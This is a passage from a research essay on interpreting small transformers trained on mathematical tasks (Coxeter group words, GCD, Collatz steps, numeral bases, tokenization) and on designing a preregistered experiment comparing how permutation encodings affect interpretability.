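For each task, Grigsby and colleagues examined where the last position of a 36-letter ShortLex word directed its attention, averaged over words of that length. In the network trained on right descents, attention followed a same-parity pattern, in which the last position attended mainly to every second letter. This led them to conjecture a rule, which they then proved without help from the model. In any shortest word of at least two letters:

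- the last letter is always a right descent;
- the second-to-last letter is a right descent exactly when the word has two equal letters, two places apart, at positions with the same parity as the word's length;
- no other letter is a right descent.

The five-letter word 12132 has 1, 1 and 2 in its odd positions. Because the two 1s are two places apart, 3 is a right descent as well as 2, even though the repeat is at the start of the word. The four-letter word 1213 has 2 and 3 in its even positions, which do not repeat, so only the last letter, 3, is a right descent.

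In the network trained on left descents, the last position gave between 44 and 51 percent of its attention to the first six letters. An even spread would have given them 17 percent. This led to the theorem that the first six letters of a ShortLex word determine its left descents, although five are enough. Working through the possible beginnings shows that a ShortLex word has two left descents, its first two letters, exactly when it begins with 121, 131, 232 or 23121. Otherwise, only its first letter is a left descent.

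Both attention patterns appeared in all four training runs. Grigsby and colleagues think experts probably already know the two results, but they found no explicit statement of either. This is still a rare case in which people found a readable pattern inside a network and turned it into a theorem, which makes it a success by the standard of usefulness discussed earlier.

### Does the network use these rules?

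The theorems are about the symmetries, so they would be true whatever the network did. Grigsby and colleagues tested the rule for left descents by hiding some of the letters from the network. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent when the network saw only the first five letters and fell below 70 percent on test words when it saw all the letters except those five.

However, they hid the later letters during training, so the experiment shows that a network can learn the task from the first five letters, as we would expect from the theorem, but not that the original network ignored the rest. Removing those letters, or attention to them, from the network already trained on full words would test that directly. The perfect score on new beginnings also doesn't show how the network used the early letters, because a network could get that score by storing the answer for every beginning of up to five letters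 and ignoring everything after it.

For right descents, the pattern leaves more of the algorithm unexplained. The rule requires comparing letters two places apart anywhere in the word. A single attention layer can compare the last position with each earlier one, but it doesn't compare the earlier letters with one another. The MLP would have to do the rest, and nobody has traced how. Grigsby and colleagues suggest looking for circuits that implement a known finite-state machine for processing these words, which includes a method for finding descents.

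Attention patterns have misled researchers before. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. The textbook method keeps track of the last bracket still open, and earlier work had found attention heads that seemed to do so. Most of the new networks didn't show that attention pattern, although all those compared were at least 97 percent accurate. Wen and colleagues also proved that a network can predict perfectly even if its second layer attends equally to every position.

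An attention pattern can also make sense overall but be misleading about which positions most affect the answer. The network in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* classified elliptic curves from a list of 128 numbers. It attended mostly to prime-numbered positions, which makes sense because the numbers there determine all the others. But when the researcher replaced activations at one position at a time, position 31 had the largest effect on the answer despite receiving almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two positions that received the most attention, but it wasn't among the ten with the largest effects.

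### Did the unique form just make the task easier?

Unlike random words, ShortLex words are as short as possible, and each symmetry has only one. The experiments changed both properties at once.

Shortness matters because the rule for right descents can fail on words that are longer than necessary. For 1212, the rule gives 1 and 2 as right descents, but 1212 means the same as 21, whose only right descent is 1. A network that receives random words has to allow for such hidden cancellations. With ShortLex words, a conversion program has already removed them. The conversion can take a fair amount of computation. *Logspace Computations in Coxeter Groups and Graph Groups* (2012) notes that programs can find ShortLex forms in time proportional to the square of a word's length, and that it is an open question whether they can do so with only logarithmic memory.

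Uniqueness matters for left descents but not for the right-descent rule, which holds for every shortest word. The words 2312312 and 2312313 are both as short as possible and have the same first six letters. The only left descent of 2312312 is 2, but 2312313 has both 2 and 3, because flips can turn it into 3231231. The theorem about the first six letters doesn't apply to 2312313, because its ShortLex form is 2312131. The ShortLex convention moves the letters that determine the left descents to the front, where a network can easily detect them.

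Something similar happens in chemistry, where *SMILES* notation represents a molecule as a string of characters. Most molecules have many valid strings, from which software can pick a standard, or *canonical*, one. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the number of bonds between two marked atoms. At its highest reasoning setting, it was right 89 percent of the time with canonical strings, but performance fell by about 40 percent with randomized ones. The canonical strings always started at one of the marked atoms, so the other atom's position in the string often revealed the number of bonds. A model that uses this shortcut might be easy to explain, but the explanation would be more about the notation than about molecules.

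### When redundancy helps

Training a network on many written forms of the same object can suggest quantities to look for inside it. In *Learning Topological Invariance*, Halverson and Ruehle (2025) described knots by braid words, which record how strands cross and follow rules much like those for reflections. Each knot has infinitely many braid words. They trained networks to assign nearly the same internal vector to all the words for one knot and different vectors to different knots. To do this, a network has to compute something that depends on the knot rather than on the word. Mathematicians already know many such quantities, called *invariants*.

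Halverson and Ruehle then trained simpler networks to predict the vectors from known invariants. In every set-up they tested, the vectors correlated strongly with the Goeritz matrix, a table of numbers calculated from a drawing of the knot. This is evidence about what information the vectors contain, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. With a unique encoding, the network could have told the knots apart by any feature of their words, so the encoding wouldn't have pushed it towards invariants in the same way.

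A redundant encoding is a fair test only if the choice of form is unrelated to the answer. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, found that the two were related in ClinTox, a data set used to test toxicity predictions. It had 96 molecules whose rings were written in an alternative style, and all 96 were labelled "positive". When the researchers rewrote only those molecules in the test set, without changing their chemical structure, a trained model's score fell from 0.967 to 0.663, where guessing scores 0.5.

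Unique forms don't always improve performance either. *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026) studied AI systems that simplify descriptions of groups. A system that converted every description to a canonical form solved about 25 fewer problems than one with the symmetry built into the network.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could write each symmetry in a set in three ways: as its ShortLex word, as a shortest word picked at random, and as its *mirrored* ShortLex word, which is the one among its shortest words that comes first in dictionary order when read from right to left. All three words for a symmetry would have the same length. The training and test sets should contain different symmetries, not just different words, and the trained networks should be about equally accurate.

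Training networks on the randomly picked words would test whether uniqueness matters for right descents. If these networks also followed the same-parity pattern and analysts could explain them just as easily, short words would be enough, even if they weren't unique.

Testing mirrored words would separate the effect of uniqueness from the effect of where the decisive letters are. Each object has exactly one mirrored word, just as it has exactly one ShortLex word, but mirrored words put the letters that decide the right descents at the end, while those that decide the left descents can be far from either end. If uniqueness itself makes networks easier to explain, both conventions should beat randomly picked words on both tasks. If the position of the decisive letters matters instead, ShortLex should have the advantage on left descents and mirrored words on right descents. The experimenter would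 have to ask only about whole words, because the beginning of a mirrored word isn't always a mirrored word.

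## What do experiments with written numbers show?

The same rule lets us write numbers in any base, so numbers have many more encodings than permutations, which have only a handful of standard ones, each built on a different idea. For example, 37 has the digits 3, 7 in base 10, the digits 1, 0, 1 in base 6 (one 36, no sixes and one unit) and the digits 1, 6 in base 31 (one 31 and six units). Each digit can be a single token, even in base 31, where the digits run from 0 to 30. An experimenter can therefore train networks on the same task in dozens of bases and look for patterns that six encodings would be too few to show.

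### Greatest common divisors

In an early study, *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to take two numbers up to a million and find the largest number that divides both. Each experiment used the same base for the inputs and the answer. Accuracy for the best of six runs ranged from 61.3 percent in base 31 to 96.8 percent in base 420.

Charton found that one rule accounted for nearly all the answers, right and wrong. Each network could detect certain divisors, and it answered with the largest of them that divided both numbers. In base 10, the divisors it could detect were the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For example, the greatest common divisor of 42 and 70 is 14, but the base-10 network could detect neither 7 nor 14, so the rule gives 2. The network answered 2 for every test pair with a greatest common divisor of 14.

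The final digits of a number explain which divisors a network could detect. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4, but there is no such test for 7. In base 420, which is 4 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digit also shows whether a number is divisible by 7. Because 31 is prime, the last digit in base 31 shows only whether a number is divisible by 31. The base-31 network therefore answered 1 for almost every pair, which is correct for the 61 percent of random pairs that have no larger common divisor.

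We can check the rule by using it to predict accuracy. Two large random numbers have the greatest common divisor *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²). If a network is right exactly when every prime factor of the answer also divides the base *B*, adding up these probabilities gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\prod_{p\,\mid\,B}\frac{p^2}{p^2-1},$$

where the product runs over the primes that divide *B*.

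| Base | Primes that divide it | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Divisors up to 100 it gets right | Answer when 14 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 | 2 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 | 14 |

(Charton's own formula for bases with several prime factors is different and fits less well. For base 15 it predicts 80.3 percent, while the formula above gives 71.2 percent and the network scored 71.7.)

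Network size had almost no effect on accuracy. In base 31, accuracy stayed at about 61 percent from the smallest networks (around 300,000 weights) to the largest (around 700 million).

The base determined which rule a network learned, but the rule was about equally easy to state in every base, since only the list of divisors changed. The second-to-last column also shows that high accuracy can be misleading. A network that was right 96.8 percent of the time could find only 38 of the 100 smallest divisors, because large common divisors are rare among random pairs.

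Changing the training data had effects as large as changing the base. When Charton added many more small numbers to the training data, accuracy rose to between 94 and 99 percent in every base. The networks learned to detect small primes that don't divide the base, and still output the largest divisor they could detect.

Charton also tried training on examples in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. In base 10, the network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing. For pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9, it answered 1 at one check, 19 about half the time at the next, then 73, then 7. In base 1000, the rule eventually broke down, and at one point the network gave 18 different answers to pairs with no common divisor above 1, none of them more than 13 percent of the time. With further training it could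 find 95 of the 100 divisors, only slightly more than the 91 that Charton reached with networks that still followed the rule. These changes in behavior occurred without a change of base, so a difference in how easily people can describe two networks may come from the training data rather than the encoding.

### Long Collatz steps

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) used the same approach on a harder task, based on the Collatz sequence, and found a different relation between the base and what networks learn. The sequence starts from any positive whole number. At each step, we halve the number if it is even. If it is odd, we multiply it by 3, add 1 and halve the result.

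A *long Collatz step* goes from one odd number to another. We apply the rule for odd numbers until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. From 35, the odd rule gives 53 and then 80, and halving gives 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5. If *k* is the number of times we apply the odd rule and *k*′ is the number of halvings that follow, the answer for a starting number *n* is

$$\frac{\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{k}(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

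For 35, *k* is 2 and *k*′ is 4, and the formula gives (81 − 1)/16 = 5.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. The starting numbers were odd and went up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7 percent in bases 24 and 32 but only 25 percent in base 3.

During training, accuracy rose in jumps and paused at the same levels in every base. At each jump, a network learned to handle a new class of numbers almost perfectly but still got nearly all the remaining numbers wrong. The numbers in a class have the same *k* and *k*′ and the same final binary digits, whatever base the network's inputs are written in.

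| Binary ending | Example | Odd rule (*k*) | Halvings (*k*′) | Share of odd numbers | Accuracy with this class and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 9 → 14 → 7 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1011 | 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1101 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 00111 | 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% |

The base-3 network learned only the class in the top row, and the base-11 network learned the top two. Other networks learned more classes, but every network learned them in the same order. The networks for bases 15 and 17 were both about 81 percent accurate, and they were either both right or both wrong on 98 percent of 100,000 test numbers.

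### How the errors revealed the rule

The answer to a long Collatz step is always odd, but about a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even. These even answers made up 88 percent of its errors, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guesses. Charton and Narayanan found that in most odd bases, about 70 percent of the errors were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2, because the networks had done the arithmetic correctly but halved too few times.

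After two uses of the odd rule, for example, the base-27 network could handle at most two halvings. For a number like 35, which needs four, this pattern gives 20 instead of 5. If a number needed the odd rule more times than a network had learned to apply it, the network usually answered as if *k* were the largest value it had learned and *k*′ were 1. Charton and Narayanan conclude that finding the number of repetitions is difficult and that the arithmetic is comparatively easy.

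The same pattern was harder to see in even bases because the encoding changed the errors. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the networks learned to end nearly every answer with an odd digit. So when the base-26 network halved too few times, it tended to give an odd number close to a multiple of the right answer, usually off by 1, 13 or 169.

Some bases did better because the last digit of a number in those bases determines several of its last binary digits: five in base 32 and three in base 24. It is less clear how the networks for odd bases recognized binary endings. Charton and Narayanan tested whether transformers could learn to convert numbers from one base to another. Only 8 of 108 networks succeeded, all of them on pairs in which one base is a multiple or power of the other. They take this as evidence against the idea that the Collatz networks begin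 by converting their input to binary.

That test may have required more than the Collatz task does, because the networks need only a few of the 40 binary digits for that task. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows that transformers can learn to extract single digits when the numbers are small. Its ten-layer networks received a number below 1,000, a base from 2 to 30 and a position, and gave the digit at that position when the number is written in that base. For example, the digit in the 36s position of 37 in base 6 is 1. The networks were 99.8 percent accurate on combinations of number and base left out of training.

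Some odd bases also have a shortcut. In base 17, the sum of a number's digits leaves the same remainder as the number itself when divided by 16, and this remainder gives the number's last four binary digits. Similar shortcuts work in every base next to a power of 2, including four of the five most accurate odd bases (9, 15, 17 and 33). But they also work in bases 3, 7 and 31, which did worse, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

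### Same behaviour, perhaps different algorithms

The base determined which classes a network learned in the common-divisor task, but in the Collatz task it determined only how many classes the network had learned by the end of training. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A network can improve at finding common divisors by learning any divisor that its base makes easy to detect. A long Collatz step always depends on the number's last binary digits, so detecting divisibility by 3 or 5 doesn't help.

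Both studies infer what the networks do from their answers, without looking at weights or activations. Charton and Narayanan say their observations give a full account of the learned algorithms, but different sequences of steps can produce the same answers. Their paper describes two programs for the long Collatz step. One reads the number of repetitions from a binary ending before each loop, and the other checks after every step whether the current number is odd. The programs give the same answer on every input, and if we limited the number of repetitions in both, they would also make the same mistakes. A network might also skip the repetitions and apply the formula for each class directly.

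The base-15 and base-17 networks might therefore use different algorithms, even though they succeed and fail on nearly the same inputs. Their answers still rule out any account that predicts different errors, but analysts would have to intervene on the networks to find out which of the remaining accounts is right.

### How much data each base needs

In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) simplified the task to a single Collatz step in its usual form, where an even number *n* becomes *n*/2 and an odd one becomes 3*n* + 1. The study measured how many different training numbers a transformer needed to reach 90 percent accuracy in each of six bases. Before training the networks, Gomezjurado Gonzalez worked out how carries behave and used this to predict which bases would require the fewest training numbers.

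To calculate 3*n* + 1, we can work from the last digit to the first, multiplying each digit by 3 and adding the carry from the digit to its right. In base 6, the digit 5 becomes 15, 16 or 17, depending on the incoming carry. All three contain two sixes, so the next carry is always 2. In base 8, 15 contains one eight but 16 contains two, so the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one. A run of such digits can pass the effect of a change in the last digit all the way to the first. This can't happen in bases divisible by 3, so those bases should be easier.

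The prediction was right. Training took about 410 numbers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8, although numbers are longer in base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez then replaced 3*n* + 1 with 5*n* + 1, for which carries are simplest in bases divisible by 5. With this change, training took about 470 numbers in base 10 and about 10,000 in base 6. As with permutation encodings, how easy a base was to learn from depended on how well it suited the calculation.

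With enough training numbers, the networks became almost perfectly accurate in every base, so one-step Collatz would be a good task for comparing equally accurate networks. The carry rule also gives analysts a candidate algorithm in each base. The algorithm for 3*n* + 1 might be simpler in base 6, where each output digit depends on only two input digits, but the study doesn't test this.

Linear probes could mislead an analyst comparing bases. In base 8, a probe could read the remainder on division by 16 perfectly from a trained network, an untrained network or the input digits themselves. The probe did better on the trained network only for quantities that combine many digits, such as the first digit of the answer, which it read with 99.5 percent accuracy from the trained network, 85.2 percent from the untrained one and 60.7 percent from the input. The encoding determines which quantities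 are easy to read without any training, so the analyst should also probe an untrained network and the input digits for each base.

### Does the base shape internal representations?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to the number-token embeddings of transformers trained to add six-digit numbers in base 10, 15 or 16. In the base-10 network, the probes could perfectly read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could read remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they did no better than chance.

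Fu and colleagues attribute this to how each base factors. A remainder on division by 10 is determined by the remainders on division by 2 and 5, so a network can split the addition of last digits into two smaller problems. It can do the same in base 15, using 3 and 5, but not in base 16, because the only prime factor of 16 is 2. These results are evidence that the base can affect a network's internal representations as well as its accuracy, although the probes don't show what algorithm uses those representations.

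The same paper compares numbers split over several tokens with numbers written as single tokens. Networks that added numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits, learned the same features with either of two optimizers. When every number was a single token, the features varied with the optimizer and the random initialization. An encoding that leads to the same features every time would help analysts, because an explanation of one network would be more likely to apply to another. But the tokens may not be the only cause of the variation, because the single-token task also had much smaller numbers and only about 500,000 different questions, and at least one of its networks never generalized.

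Fu and colleagues warn that the wave patterns analysts often look for in networks that do arithmetic also appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Both this count and language models' embeddings show peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, so such peaks are weak evidence that a network has learned to calculate.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) varies only the order of the output digits. Its small transformers add four numbers and write the sum either from left to right or in reverse. With both orders, the networks learned the higher digits before the lower ones, even though starting with the last digit should suit the textbook method, in which carries move from right to left. As with the long Collatz steps, the order of learning didn't follow the encoding.

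Of these studies, *Represented Is Not Computed* comes closest to reverse engineering, because it causally tests candidate intermediate steps in its trained networks. But it includes the base in each question and uses a single network for all bases, so it doesn't compare encodings. None of the studies that train separate networks in different bases uses interventions to work out the networks' algorithms.

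### Input or output?

In the experiments with common divisors, Collatz steps, and addition in bases 10, 15 and 16, changing the base changed how both the inputs and the answers were written. A difference between bases could therefore arise because some inputs are easier to read or some answers are easier to write.

To separate these effects, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, using four combinations of input and output format. Each network received each number either as three single-digit tokens or as one whole-number token, and wrote the sum in one of the same two forms. One network, for example, received 347 and 231 as one token each and wrote their sum, 578, as three single-digit tokens.

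Baeumel and colleagues argue that the output form matters most because a network trains on one output token at a time. If the sum is a single token, the network has to compute all its digits at once and gets no credit for getting only some of them right. Splitting the sum into three tokens lets the network compute one digit at a time, with separate feedback on each.

In the main experiment, the digits ran from units to hundreds, so every carry was available when the network needed it. At the setting that Baeumel and colleagues highlight, the training curves show that networks with the same output form learned at similar speeds and with similar reliability, regardless of input form. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the effects of tokenization are largely independent of the input.

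Their accuracy figures don't fully support this. The table shows average accuracy for the best saved networks of each kind, five with the units written first and four in a second experiment with the hundreds written first.

| Input | Output | Units first | Hundreds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
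| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 89.9% |

With the units first, in networks with whole-number inputs and outputs, switching the input to digits raised accuracy by 13.6 points, and switching the output instead raised it by 13.3. Either change removed most of the errors, so the input mattered about as much as the output. With the hundreds first, the output seems to have mattered more, since switching it raised accuracy by 10.1 points and switching the input raised it by 5.8.

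The bottom row also shows how much chance may contribute. When every number is a single token, reversing its digits only renames the tokens, which by the earlier symmetry argument can't affect training. The 4.6-point gap between 85.3 and 89.9 percent must therefore come from random starts and the choice of which networks to report. A difference of 13.6 points is much larger than this gap, but one of 5.8 points is only slightly larger.

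Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the network starts its answer. With the units first, the probes could recover all three digits of the sum to some extent when the network was about to write it as a whole number. When the network was about to write the sum digit by digit, they could recover the first digit but did little better than chance on the others.

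The input form made a clear difference when the networks wrote the hundreds digit first. In this order, a network has to account for carries from digits it hasn't written yet, so information about those digits is useful from the start. Among networks that wrote separate digits, probes read the second digit of the sum with 69 percent accuracy if the inputs were whole numbers, but only 29 percent if they were digits. For the third digit, the figures were 56 and 13 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. All these networks answered every test question correctly and wrote their answers in the same form, so differences in accuracy or output form can't explain the gap. The input encoding changed what a probe could read, but that doesn't show whether the networks used different algorithms or were harder to interpret.

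For the other studies, we can only judge how likely it is that the input was responsible. In base 31, 14 is a single token and no harder to write than 1, so the network that answered 1 probably failed to detect the divisor in its input. Charton and Narayanan also trained networks to give only *k* and *k*′, two small numbers that are written the same way in most bases. The networks for bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 were always right, while those for odd bases never did better than answering 1 and 1, which is right a quarter of the time. Since the notation for the outputs hardly varied between bases, most of that gap must come from the input. The internal representations that Fu and colleagues found are harder to attribute to the input, because their networks use the same embedding table to read and write numbers.

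Experiments with permutations have the same problem when the answer is another permutation, as in composition or finding an inverse. If the input and the answer both change from lists to cycles, the experimenter can't tell which change made the difference. Tasks where the form of the answer stays fixed avoid this. In Kvinge's experiment on mHeight, the answer was always one of the same three numbers, so the large gap between lists and cycles came from the input.

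## How should the test be run?

Earlier studies have used most of the methods in the design proposed below, but nobody has published an experiment that combines them to compare how easily people can explain networks trained on different encodings.

### Networks, tasks and encodings

The objects are the 40,320 permutations of eight items. An experimenter can run a finished network on every one of them, but nobody would accept a list of 40,320 answers as an explanation. The networks learn three tasks:

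| Task | Possible answers | Most common answer | Accuracy from always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 to 28 | 14 | 9.5% |
| Parity | Even or odd | Equally common | 50% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 1 to 8 | 4 | 43.5% |

Each network learns one task from one encoding. There are four encodings, shown here for 31254678, which is the earlier example with three fixed points added:

| Encoding | Written form | Tokens |
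|---|---|---|
| One-line notation | 3 1 2 5 4 6 7 8 | 8 |
| Cycle notation without brackets | 8 7 6 4 5 1 3 2 | 8 |
| Lehmer code | 2 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 8 |
| Reduced word | s2 s1 s4 | 0 to 28 |

The cycle form follows the bracket-free convention described earlier. It uses the same 40,320 strings as one-line notation, so input length and vocabulary can't explain a difference in results between the two.

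Parity is the fairest task for comparing these two encodings because neither shows the answer directly. In the list form, a network can find the parity by counting inversions. In the cycle form, it can instead count the numbers that are smaller than every number before them, since each of these starts a cycle.

For each of the 12 combinations of task and encoding, the experimenter trains 40 networks from different random starts. Suppose half of the networks trained on lists learn a certain algorithm, and 80 percent of those trained on cycles do. With 40 networks in each group, the experimenter has about an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. With three in each group, the experimenter would almost certainly miss it.

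All networks train on the same 24,192 permutations, whatever the encoding. Another 8,064 are used to choose training settings, and the last 8,064 are held out until the analysis is complete. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a private test set in the same way.

### Keeping everything else equal

The main architecture is a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and no causal mask. Its input has a start token, 28 slots and an answer token, where the network gives its answer. Encodings that need only eight slots leave the other 20 blank. Without this padding, networks trained on reduced words would usually have more positions than networks trained on those encodings, and Alur and colleagues found that even blank positions can make a task solvable. The answer is always a single token from a set that never appears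 in the input, so the output is the same for every encoding.

Small design choices can change the algorithm a network learns. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer networks to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten. With a start token, a network could count by comparing tokens in pairs, which needs very few MLP neurons. With standard attention and no start token, networks came close to perfect accuracy only when the MLP had at least 32 neurons, one for each token in the vocabulary, which is enough to keep a separate tally for each. The experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison with a second architecture, for example by adding a causal mask and training ten networks for each combination of encoding and architecture.

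Each combination also needs the same amount of tuning, such as 20 trial settings of learning rate and weight decay. Kvinge chose PermuFormer's settings by informal exploration and says they are probably not optimal. Informal exploration is reasonable for a single network, but in a comparison, settings that happened to suit lists could make lists look like the better encoding.

The networks should be compared at equal performance, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared sparse and ordinary models at the same loss. Analysts should receive the checkpoint at which each network first reached, say, 99.5 percent accuracy on the tuning set. The experimenter also has to report how many networks never reached it. If 38 of the 40 list networks reach the threshold but only 12 of the 40 cycle networks do, those 12 may be easier to interpret than a typical cycle network.

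A permutation can have several reduced words, so the test needs a rule for choosing one. Most simple rules reproduce another encoding. For example, the first word in dictionary order consists of runs with falling indices, such as s2 s1 and s4, and the lengths of these runs count the inversions for each value. It is safer to choose one reduced word at random for each permutation and use that word in every network.

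Two control groups use the strings of one-line notation. In one, the digits are renamed, which shouldn't affect training. In the other, called the *scrambled* encoding, a random table assigns a string to each permutation. This encoding carries the same information as one-line notation, but the string for a new permutation reveals nothing about the answer. A network trained on it can memorize the training examples but can only guess on the rest, so an analyst who reports a short algorithm for that network has made a mistake.

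A milder scramble keeps the Lehmer code but renames its digits differently at each position. A network can still find lengths by learning the value of each of the 36 pairs of position and digit. Comparing networks trained on this code with networks trained on the ordinary one would show how much it helps for a digit to mean the same thing at every position.

### A worked example: finding the length

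With the Lehmer code, the network only has to add up eight digits. Attention computes averages rather than sums, and Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, had to allow for this when they translated counting programs into transformers. If the answer token attends equally to the eight digits of 31254678, it receives

$$\frac{2+0+0+1+0+0+0+0}{8}=0.375.$$

The network then has to multiply by 8 to get 3, or learn which average goes with which answer. One attention layer is enough.

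With a reduced word, each letter can count as 1 and each blank as 0. A three-letter word then averages 3/28 over the 28 slots, and each extra letter adds about 0.036. Without blanks, every word would average 1, so the network would have to use the start token. If it attends evenly to the start token and the letters, the letters' share of attention is 3/4 for a three-letter word, 27/28 for 27 letters and 28/29 for 28 letters. The last two differ by only about 0.001, so long words are hard to tell apart. But with blanks, a network can take the shortcut mentioned earlier and find the last filled slot.

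With one-line notation, attending equally to every entry is useless at first. Every list contains each digit once and fills the same eight positions, so the average of the token and position vectors is the same for all 40,320 permutations. The network has to compare entries, and the eight entries form 28 pairs.

Two layers could do this. In the first, each position attends equally to the start token and to every later entry smaller than its own. If there are *c* such entries, the start token receives 1/(*c* + 1) of the attention, which the MLP can turn into *c*. For the 3 at the start of 31254678, the share is 1/3 and *c* is 2. The first layer makes all 28 comparisons at once, after which the eight positions hold the Lehmer code. The second layer can then average it.

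Networks trained on cycles could convert them to a list first. In the cycle form, the value of σ(*x*) is usually the token after *x*. If that token starts a new cycle, or if *x* comes last, σ(*x*) is the smallest token up to and including *x*. One head can fetch the next token, another can fetch the smallest, and the MLP can choose between them. Two more layers then compare and add, for a total of three. The main architecture has four layers so that no encoding fails only because the network is too shallow.

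These circuits are hypotheses, and each predicts different results:

| Hypothesis | Probes | Ablations | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmer code: average the digits | Length is readable from the input itself | Removing attention after the first layer does no harm | Exchanging one digit's contribution changes the answer by the difference between the digits |
| Reduced word: count the letters | Length is readable from the input itself | Blanking a middle letter lowers the answer by 1 | Exchanging one letter's contribution for another's changes nothing |
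| Reduced word: find the last filled slot | Length is readable from the input itself | Blanking a middle letter changes nothing | Exchanging the last letter's contribution for a blank's lowers the answer |
| One-line notation: compare, then average | Code digits are readable after layer 1 and length after layer 2 | Removing attention in layer 1 ruins the answers | After layer 1, exchanging one position's activations changes the answer by the difference between the digits |
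| Cycles: convert, compare, then average | σ(*x*) is readable after layer 1, digits after layer 2 and length after layer 3 | Removing attention in layer 1 ruins the answers | The same exchange works after layer 2 but not after layer 1 |

For example, suppose a list network receives 21436587, which has the code (1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0) and length 4. After the first layer, the analyst replaces the activations at the first position with those from 31254678, whose code starts with 2. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should become 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. If the network instead counts the larger entries before each position, the first position always contributes 0, and the answer should stay at 4. If later layers compare the raw entries again, the answer may change in some other way. A swap that has no effect would still match the first prediction for about one random pair in eight, because the two codes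 start with the same digit that often.

A linear probe can closely estimate a permutation's length (its number of inversions) from the input list alone, by multiplying each position by its entry and adding up the results. Across all permutations of eight items, this sum accounts for 96 percent of the variation in length, with a typical error of about 0.8 inversions. A probe could therefore reach an *R²* of 0.96 on a network that has computed nothing. The analyst should count how often the probe gives the exact length and compare the result with that for an untrained network.

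Interchange interventions can also mislead, because the effect of a swap can travel through dormant or parallel pathways (*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, 2026). An account should therefore pass both the interchange tests and the ablations on new inputs before it counts as faithful.

### Deciding in advance what would count

The three tasks give 18 pairs of encodings to compare. If each pair is compared on four scores besides faithfulness (size, proof length, recovery and usefulness), the experimenter makes 72 comparisons. Even if the encodings made no difference, about 3.6 of these would cross the 5 percent threshold by chance. *Preregistration*, publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, prevents the experimenter from choosing the main result afterwards.

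The risk is even greater when AI agents do the analysis, because each extra run takes little effort. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports a simulation that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the result ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Under the paper's template, researchers fix the exact model version, prompts, settings, main outcome and rules for excluding data in advance, and disclose their pilot tests.

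The main comparison could be between networks that learn parity from lists and networks that learn it from cycles. Each group would be scored by the share of its networks for which an analyst finds a faithful account within one working day. The plan should also list the candidate algorithms, the results expected from each, and the inputs for every swap. One prediction can come from Scullen and colleagues, whose networks converged across encodings on the longest increasing subsequence but varied more on other tasks.

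Reverse engineering often turns up algorithms that nobody listed in advance. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes a proposal for such open-ended work, in which researchers update the registration as they go. An analyst could add a new candidate algorithm at any time, with a date, and would then have to test it on networks other than the ones that prompted it. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress, and reports that AI research venues don't require it.

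### Analysts who don't know the hypothesis

Analysts have to know a network's encoding to tell what its tokens mean, but they don't need to know that the study compares encodings or which one the experimenter expects to do better. Each analyst gets a network, a definition of its encoding, the task and a time limit. The experimenter draws the networks at random because Barez and colleagues observe that existing work often reports results on carefully selected examples.

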